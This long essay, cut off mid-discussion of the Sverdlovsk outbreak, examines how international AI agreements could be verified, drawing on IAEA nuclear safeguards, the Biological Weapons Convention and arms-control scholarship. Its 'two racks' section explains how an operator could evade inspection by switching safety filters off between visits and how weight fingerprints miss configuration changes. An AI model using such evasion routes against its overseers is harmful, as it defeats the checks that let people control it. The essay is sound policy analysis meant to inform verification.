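# Verifying limits on capabilities that software can switch on: what biological and nuclear arms control imply for AI agreements

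## What verification does, and what changes when the limit is on software

Verification is how one party to an agreement gets evidence that another party is keeping it. In arms control, the parties are states, which usually don't trust each other, and the agreement limits a weapon or the means of making one. Governments have checked each other's nuclear promises for more than half a century, but the main treaty against biological weapons has never had its own verification system. More recently, researchers have begun asking how governments could check promises about artificial intelligence, where a dangerous capability may lie in a file or a setting, and the machines that run it look the same whether or not the capability is present.

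Many arms control agreements have no verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a forum for raising complaints. Two treaties on weapons of mass destruction show how widely verification varies.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It forbids every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through a system called safeguards, which is meant to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

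The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a treaty with no formal inspection process, under which members can consult one another and share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union joined but built a secret weapons programme, which defectors revealed.

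### What a verifier has to establish

Verification usually begins with a declaration, a state's own account of what it holds or does. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares three plants holding 40 kg of plutonium between them. An inspector can check that the declaration is correct by visiting the three plants and weighing the plutonium, but those visits would not reveal an undeclared fourth plant. Completeness is harder to establish because the inspector has to become confident that no such plant exists anywhere in the country.

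*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same pair to AI and splits it further. A company or government could lie about what it ran on its chips. It could also report honestly on work that breaks the rule and hope that nobody notices. Or it could run something unreported in a declared data centre, or build an undeclared one. A cheat would pick whichever of these the inspectors watch least, so verification is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

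A correct finding is also of little use if it arrives too late. *Coming to Terms with Security* (UNIDIR and VERTIC, 2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute and a London research group, proposes judging a verification system by whether it has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation while the other parties can still respond. How long they have depends on breakout time, the time it takes to move from permitted activity to a prohibited capability. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates that a state with its workshops ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, but three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use these estimates to decide how often to return.

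Verification can be useful without providing certainty. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that even modest verification can deter cheating, because a government considering it can't know whether or how soon it would be caught. Verification also lets honest governments show that they are complying, which is a large part of why they accept it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Inspectors check declarations by visiting sites. Routine inspections follow a schedule that the host knows in advance, though many systems add random or short-notice visits. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Wasil and colleagues note that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and the host cannot refuse it. However, requesting one amounts to an accusation, and UNIDIR and VERTIC found that states had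 seldom used the right.

States also monitor each other through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. These don't require the other side's cooperation, but the other side can still help. In the START I treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open the roofs of missile silos on request so that the other side could count what was inside by satellite.

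Violations also come to light because people talk. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and in 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear work that Iran had kept secret. These two cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody can count the programmes on which everyone kept quiet. In Iran, the IAEA already had inspectors with a legal right to follow up, and they found violations, whereas the BWC had no inspectors to send. For AI, Baker and colleagues give whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as much weight as technical devices, since these sources need no new hardware. They caution that success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

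Inspectors relying on this evidence may miss a real violation or raise a false alarm about a compliant state. The IAEA quantifies both risks. When inspectors sample items in a store, they choose a 20%, 50% or 90% target probability of catching a missing amount, depending on how much the case matters. When they test whether the books balance, they typically set the chance of a false alarm at around 1%.

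Even a false-alarm rate of one per cent matters when inspectors check many sites. The agency's field checks covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If inspectors ran one such test at each of 1,300 sites and every state was honest, they would still get about 13 alarms. If states were cheating at two of those sites and the test caught nine cheats in ten, inspectors would get about 15 alarms, of which 13 would be false. They could reduce the false alarms by reacting only to bigger discrepancies, but then they would miss more small thefts. An alarm is therefore mostly a reason to investigate further, and a verifier with no right to do so can't resolve the suspicion.

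Access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected state, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. Negotiators have found partial solutions. Hosts may shroud equipment that a treaty doesn't cover. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister, but only at a resolution that showed the type of missile without revealing its design.

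### What an AI system consists of

AI terms matter here because different rules apply to different parts of the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes how developers build AI systems.

An AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In training, a developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Training produces a file of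 weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it like any other.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, for example to make it better at medicine or to stop it from refusing certain requests. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of a stronger model.

Running a model means having it compute an answer from an input. This takes code, which is the ordinary software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. It also takes a configuration, which includes the standing instructions, the tools the model may use, the filters that block some questions or answers, and the computing time allowed for each answer. For example, ChatGPT is a set of models plus a chat window, content filters and web access.

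Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once someone gives it tools, a memory and more computing time, and that the capability then resides in the surrounding software as much as in the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, compares changes to the software around a model with changes to its weights, and finds a limit to what the software can add. On one task, writing fast code for a particular chip, further training produced techniques that the original model never did, however good the software around it. Better settings can supply reference material and get more out of what a model has already learned, but some skills came only with new weights.

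### Two racks

Two server racks in a data centre can have the same number of the same chips and identical copies of the same model weights, and may differ only by a few lines in a settings file. Suppose the first runs a help desk for a drug company. A filter blocks any question or answer about growing dangerous pathogens, the model has no tools, and the operator allows it a few seconds of computing per answer. The second has no filter. Its model can write and run programs, search the web and keep notes, and the operator lets it work on a single problem for hours. If the weights contain enough knowledge of biology or hacking, the second rack could be far more useful to someone planning an attack.

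An inspector could count the racks, note the chips' serial numbers and trace the cables without finding any difference between the first rack and the second. A power meter would be of limited help, because the second rack works longer on each answer, but the first could draw as much electricity by serving thousands of short questions at once. Network traffic might give her a hint, since web searches leave the building, but encryption would hide their content, and a tool that runs inside the rack sends nothing out.

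Suppose the operator also lets the inspector check the weights in both racks against a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, published earlier so that a later substitution can be detected. Both racks would match, giving her good evidence that each holds the declared model, but she would still know nothing about the filters. If the operator had fine-tuned the weights in the second rack, the fingerprint would have differed, and she would know that something had changed but not what.

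With full access to the running systems, an inspector could read the settings, put test questions to each model and probably find the difference in an afternoon. But her finding would hold only for that afternoon, because the operator could switch the filter on before she arrives and off after she leaves. That takes minutes, whereas a bomb-maker starting from low-enriched uranium needs months. The inspection would also bring her close to the weights, the code and the customers' questions, which are what a company or an army most wants to keep secret.

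Baker and colleagues describe chips and attached devices that could keep a record between inspectors' visits, but they expect cheaters to find ways around them until the engineering improves considerably. They also consider only activity on thousands of chips over several months. Two racks fall well below that threshold, and Baker and colleagues concede that a leading model might not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

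### Four things an agreement could limit

A limit on AI could apply to hardware, training runs, finished models or uses, and the results for the two racks differ under each.

A hardware rule would cap the number of advanced chips, or restrict who may hold them and where. Both racks count equally toward the cap, so the inspector doesn't need to know what either is doing. The rule is also blunt, because the rack running the help desk uses up as much of the quota as the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty aimed at AI far beyond human ability, uses this kind of blunt rule as a fallback. Where monitoring cannot show that chips are free of prohibited work, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

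Limits on training runs would forbid training new models above some amount of compute, or require a license for it. Existing legal thresholds are already based on compute. The verifier would have to show that chips were not used for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a hard problem even for big sites, and finds no easy way to exempt small ones, because better algorithms get more from each chip and developers can spread one run across many sites. A training limit would not cover the two racks, because their model already exists.

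An agreement could instead limit finished models, such as by requiring tests for dangerous abilities before deployment. The verifier then needs to know that the model in service is the one that was tested, which a fingerprint of the weights would largely establish. But both racks would pass if the testers had examined the model only as the help desk runs it.

Only a rule on uses, such as a duty to keep the filters on or a ban on some military task, distinguishes between the two racks. Such a rule most closely targets what people fear, but verifying it requires the evidence that is hardest to get. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a partial limit, because a single forbidden missile proves a breach. A rule on uses lacks this advantage because it permits the model, the chips and the building and forbids only one way of running them, so an inspector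 has no forbidden object to find.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects checking AI to be much like arms control, with information that is incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured, but thinks it is possible. Wan and colleagues worry that military AI will follow the BWC, with signed treaties and voluntary reports but no verification. Both views rely on history, which can be interpreted in more than one way. To the extent that nuclear safeguards worked, the reason may be that inspectors could count plutonium, in which case much depends on whether chips can serve the same purpose. If the safeguards worked because governments wanted them to, chips matter less. We therefore need to understand why the nuclear and biological records differ before we can judge which of them AI resembles.

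## The view that countable material made nuclear safeguards work

One explanation for why nuclear safeguards have worked is that inspectors can count the material a bomb requires. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a state that has neither can't make one, however good its scientists are. If inspectors can account for all of that material in a country, they don't have to find the weapons workshop or guess what the government intends.

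Both materials are hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment, which raises that share, usually takes thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium hardly exists in nature but forms in reactor fuel. Extracting it takes a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel behind thick shielding.

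The materials are also easier to measure than most things governments hide. They give off radiation that identifies them, and a laboratory can work out their composition from a tiny sample. Nobody can copy them, and a kilogram of plutonium that leaves one room must be somewhere else, minus a small, predictable loss to radioactive decay. An inspector can therefore audit a plant much as an accountant audits a bank.

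*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) severely criticises how the IAEA does this audit. But Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, still regards being able to show that nothing has gone missing from declared plants as the foundation of the whole system.

### How the agency keeps the books

Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, and aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means removing material from peaceful use to make weapons "or for purposes unknown",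 so the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

The state first declares its nuclear material. Mines are exempt because the full controls start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The state then divides its plants into material balance areas, which are zones, such as a storeroom or a production line, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records each movement and takes stock, usually once a year. The resulting list gives the type, quantity, location and form of all the material in the area (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the list with the plant's records and measure a sample of the items.

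At a power reactor this is mostly counting, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. Plants that handle powders, gases or solutions are harder, and there inspectors rely on the material balance equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. According to its records, 600 kg should remain. If the staff measure only 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly inaccurate.

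The agency judges how serious a gap is by comparing it with the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium, so the missing 40 kg would be five significant quantities. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched and 75 kg if it is not. These values depend on policy as well as physics. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

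The agency bases its detection deadlines on how long it estimates a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if the material is still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency cautiously assumes the state has already built and tested its conversion workshops and made the bomb's non-nuclear parts. Even so, one month is too long for plutonium metal, which such a state could convert in little more than a week.

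INFCIRC/153 also protects the state from the inspectors. On routine visits they may see only agreed points in the plant and its records. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium and a week's notice at most others, though they may make some visits unannounced. The document also caps their working time. For a plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms of plutonium, so 8,000 kg allows about 2,700 days, or nine inspectors working full time. A plant with four times as much plutonium would get only twice as many days. Governments could accept inspectors on these terms partly because nuclear plants had little to do with their armed forces.

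### What the measurements can miss

If the plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year takes stock annually with a measurement error of 1%, the standard deviation, or typical size of the error, is 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the plant's records will differ from its measured stock by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspectors would set the alarm threshold at a shortfall of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But they would miss a theft of exactly 132 kg half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. A loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger for them to catch it 95% of the time. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

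If someone took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. Lyman suggests tolerating more false alarms, as air passengers do at security checks. But for a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg theft at this plant, inspectors would have to set the threshold so low that the alarm would go off in about 94 of every 100 years without a theft. They need better measurements or another kind of evidence.

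The example is close to a real case, the large Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used the same formula and the same 1% error and put the plant's smallest detectable loss at 246 kg a year.

Working plants have also failed to account for large amounts of plutonium. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the unaccounted-for plutonium grew to about 69 kg by 1994, and the operator blamed powder stuck inside the equipment. The agency wanted the equipment cut open, but the operator resisted, and the dispute continued until an American campaign group made it public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, which reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg by late 1996. At the reprocessing plant on the same site, Japan admitted in 2003 to a discrepancy of 206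 kg that had built up since 1977. It later cut the figure to 59 kg by attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman's complaint is that for years the accounts could not rule out theft at Tokai, though he doesn't claim that any occurred.

An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested how well plutonium accounting could detect a loss. A broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, and nobody noticed for eight months, although the operator had earlier described the plant's accounting as close to real time. The first warning still came from the staff who kept the plutonium accounts, because several of the safety instruments that should have caught the leak were not working.

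### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

One way to find smaller losses is to take stock more often. With monthly accounts, the example plant handles about 667 kg per period. One per cent of that is 6.7 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably find falls to 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. Getting down to 8 kg would mean taking stock about every 11 days. That figure is optimistic because it ignores errors in measuring the material still inside the plant. An operator also cannot stop and empty a large plant that often, so staff have to estimate much of the stock from sensors while the plant runs.

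A patient thief could also take less than a kilogram a month. Inspectors can look for that by adding up the monthly results. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole year is about 23 kg instead of 80 kg. But if one instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors don't cancel, and the yearly figure is no better than before.

Seals and cameras help without measuring anything. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera over a door or a crane records what moves. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the last measurement still holds and nobody needs to repeat it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. A thief would have to get the plutonium past the cameras and also keep the loss within the measurement error.

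INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complementary. At the example plant, inspectors would have to rely heavily on the seals and cameras, since the accounts alone could miss enough material for 30 bombs. A better version of the view is that inspectors succeed because the material is solid enough to lock up and watch, and because they can measure it again if a seal breaks or a camera fails. The example weakens the simplest version, in which they succeed because they can weigh everything.

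### When the declaration is false

All of this applies to material that a state has declared. The IAEA has acknowledged that the system concentrated on declared stocks until the early 1990s, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its declared material was under safeguards. North Korea's declaration was also false, but in that case inspectors found the evidence in the material itself.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment two years earlier. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel. North Korea had made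 more than it declared, though the samples couldn't show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

To find out, the agency asked in early 1993 to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. INFCIRC/153 allows such special inspections, but the agency has to consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's board can declare the inspection "essential and urgent", and if that fails, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the NPT, and the board reported it to the Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

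The inspectors had done their job by detecting the breach. Governments were responsible for stopping it, and they had more than a decade of warning before the test. North Korea is one of the best results for safeguards if they are judged on catching the false declaration, but among the worst if they are judged on whether the state got the bomb.

South Africa, by contrast, wanted to show that it had given up its weapons. It had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, but it did not reveal this until 1993. Inspectors had to establish that it had kept no highly enriched uranium back. South Africa had destroyed most of its weapon design documents, but the enrichment plant's operating records survived. The inspectors used these to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declared stock. South Africa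 also let them visit any site they asked to see. The calculation had a margin of error, so it could not rule out a small hidden reserve. Still, the case shows that inspectors can check a programme they never saw in operation if the records survive and the government helps.

Iraq and North Korea led the agency to write the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement adopted in 1997 to help inspectors judge whether a declaration is complete. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at a day's notice, and take environmental samples there, as they already could at declared plants. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Cleaning a building rarely removes every particle, and each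 uranium particle shows how far it was enriched. In 2023, samples from an Iranian plant that was supposed to enrich uranium to 60% contained particles enriched to almost 84%. Iran said this was an unintended fluctuation.

Inspectors still need to know which building to sample. Krawec says the agency now compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with outside information, such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. Several of the 24 tools in her survey don't involve measuring nuclear material, which is a fair objection to giving counting all the credit. In practice, measurements and outside information depend on each other. A tip can direct inspectors to a building, but it can't show what happened inside, as a sample often can.

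The wider safeguards system has gaps that sampling cannot fill. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Lyman reports that even the agency's head of safeguards conceded that it would not uncover every hidden activity. Safeguards barely cover the states that already have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2024 the agency checked only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT, and only specific items in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined. Nobody knows how many other governments would have tried to build a bomb if there had been no safeguards, and the IAEA's glossary calls the deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

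### Iran

The IAEA has been investigating Iran on and off since an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). Iran maintained that it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at two sites, and Iran then admitted that it had run tests with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. The particles seem to have come mostly from second-hand parts imported from Pakistan. The samples exposed a false declaration but did not show that Iran had made bomb material.

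How much the inspectors could see after that depended on politics. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 until February 2006, when the board sent its case to the Security Council. Iran applied it again under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, but stopped in February 2021, after the United States left the deal. In 2019 the inspectors had begun a new investigation into uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance.

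Throughout these disputes the agency kept a precise count of Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the enriched stock at 9,874.9 kg when the war began on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that material would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has accumulated such material. But a safeguards agreement sets no ceiling on enrichment, so the inspectors could report exactly how close Iran was getting to breakout but had no authority to stop it.

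Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). They also ended the agency's count of Iran's nuclear material, because the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. After further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026, inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

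The agency now can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. It also doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran owns, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the war, and inspectors were due to visit it on the morning the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying.

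Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency that month that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening further attacks. Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. This is an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off, since a state that expects more air strikes has good reason not to reveal where its uranium is. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called Iran's response stonewalling. Murphy reports that they also pointed out that the agency saw no technical obstacle to inspectors returning.

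If inspectors return, they can weigh the material Iran shows them and subtract the total from 440.9 kg. If they found 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain roughly one significant quantity of uranium-235. Iran could say that the missing material lies under a collapsed tunnel, and the inspectors would have to dig to test that claim.

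## The view that biology gave inspectors nothing to count

If inspectors return to Iran, they can start from the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium they had recorded before the war, but no inspector could have a similar figure for anthrax. Some researchers therefore think biological weapons lack a verification system because of the nature of biology. In their view, even willing governments would have struggled to build one, because germs are hard to keep track of and laboratories have many good reasons to grow them.

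### Why germs have no significant quantity

Significant quantities make sense for plutonium because nobody can grow 8 kg of it from a gram. Living agents reproduce, and a population that doubles thirty times becomes about a billion times larger, so an inspector can infer little about next month's stock from the size of today's. Suppose a laboratory lawfully keeps twenty vials of a bacterium for vaccine research, and a technician takes a trace from one to grow elsewhere. All twenty vials are still in the freezer and the records still balance, just as a file of AI weights stays where it was after someone copies it.

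A government could also destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a hidden sample. Inspectors would then have to use the government's records to work out what it had made, as they did in South Africa. But the records of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, would show only when it ran, and in that time it could have made beer (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*), a vaccine or a weapon.

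Very small amounts can also matter. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site and killed at least 66 people. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. An army attacking a large area would need much more, and a large stockpile is easier to find. But no amount of a biological agent is small enough for inspectors to ignore safely, whereas they can ignore a few grams of plutonium.

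Defensive research makes the problem worse. Scientists testing a vaccine need the organism that causes the disease, and they need to understand how it infects people. The BWC allows this work. It bans any agent whose type or amount has no peaceful justification, such as protecting people from disease, rather than listing forbidden organisms or amounts. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, praise this wording because it covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972. But it also makes a breach depend on the owner's intent, which they consider practically impossible to prove. The IAEA has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove what missing plutonium is for.

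### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) turn this argument into a general theory. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and they ask why governments have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others. They start from the transparency–security trade-off, which Vaynman had analysed earlier with Andrew Coe, and argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is.

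One factor is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. When the two versions look alike, inspectors have to get much closer to find a violation.

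The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on how cheaply people can add new ones. Integration matters because it determines what else an inspector would see. An inspector checking a ban on armed drones at a drone factory might also learn the weak points of other military drones and the design of a valuable commercial one. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, and assume that governments worry most about military secrets.

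The two properties give four combinations.

| Technology | What the theory predicts | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | The best prospects, because inspectors need little access and would learn few other secrets | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Agreements with intrusive inspections, or with a narrow scope | 6 | Nuclear technology, biotechnology before 1953 |
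| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreements that rely on intelligence or on tightly restricted visits | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone", where only intrusive inspections would work and governments won't accept them | 5 | Cyber weapons, biotechnology after 1953 |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They split a technology into periods if its scores changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes. They wrote a case study of each episode, examining whether governments reached an agreement, how they planned to check it, and whether negotiators had trouble with detection or secrecy.

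Rockets show how a technology can become verifiable. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had reported two years earlier that Soviet space launches used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites full of equipment, while missiles had moved into hardened underground silos. The Americans could now tell them apart without visiting, so they dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments limited their missiles in the SALT agreements. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence reports from the time attributed the change to the rockets themselves.

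Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and the military ones were fairly easy to recognise. By the late 1970s both armies and companies had come to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one round, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon.

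The contrast with missiles is probably the best evidence for the theory. The same two governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck. In 1987 they accepted intrusive inspections of shorter-range missiles just as a new round of anti-satellite talks was beginning to fail. Bad relations can't easily explain why they reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons.

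Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, and operators usually keep it well away from other activities, so an inspector who sees all of an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond that industry.

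Biotechnology gets the same low score for distinguishability. Armies had few uses for biological weapons, but the civilian uses of biology kept multiplying, and by 2000 American regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Inspectors looking for weapons would have had to enter laboratories full of trade secrets. Cyber weapons have many military uses as well as civilian ones. Security firms break into their clients' networks with the same tools attackers use, to find the weak points first. Russia repeatedly proposed a cyberspace disarmament treaty at the United Nations, but the United States opposed it, and no treaty limits these weapons.

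This explanation of nuclear safeguards differs from the one based on counting. Vaynman and Volpe argue that safeguards were possible because governments could safely let inspectors in, and they have no separate variable for whether inspectors can measure anything once inside. The two explanations are broadly compatible. Governments tolerated nuclear inspectors because the visits exposed little else, and the visits were worth making because uranium and plutonium can be measured. Biology lacked both advantages, so its record alone can't show which mattered more.

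### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), its leaders decided around 1971 to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed modern genetics for years, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the programme's main advocates, saw it partly as a way to rescue civilian biology. He seems to have judged that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines.

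In 1971 a top-secret Soviet order set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. In 1974 the government openly ordered the development of biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which would have given new laboratories an ordinary reason to exist. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the programme. These worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

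The programme was nearly exposed in 1979, when people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. No inspectors could settle the matter, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

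Meselson and colleagues finally reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families. From these they worked out where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip that ran from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, 4 km south. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

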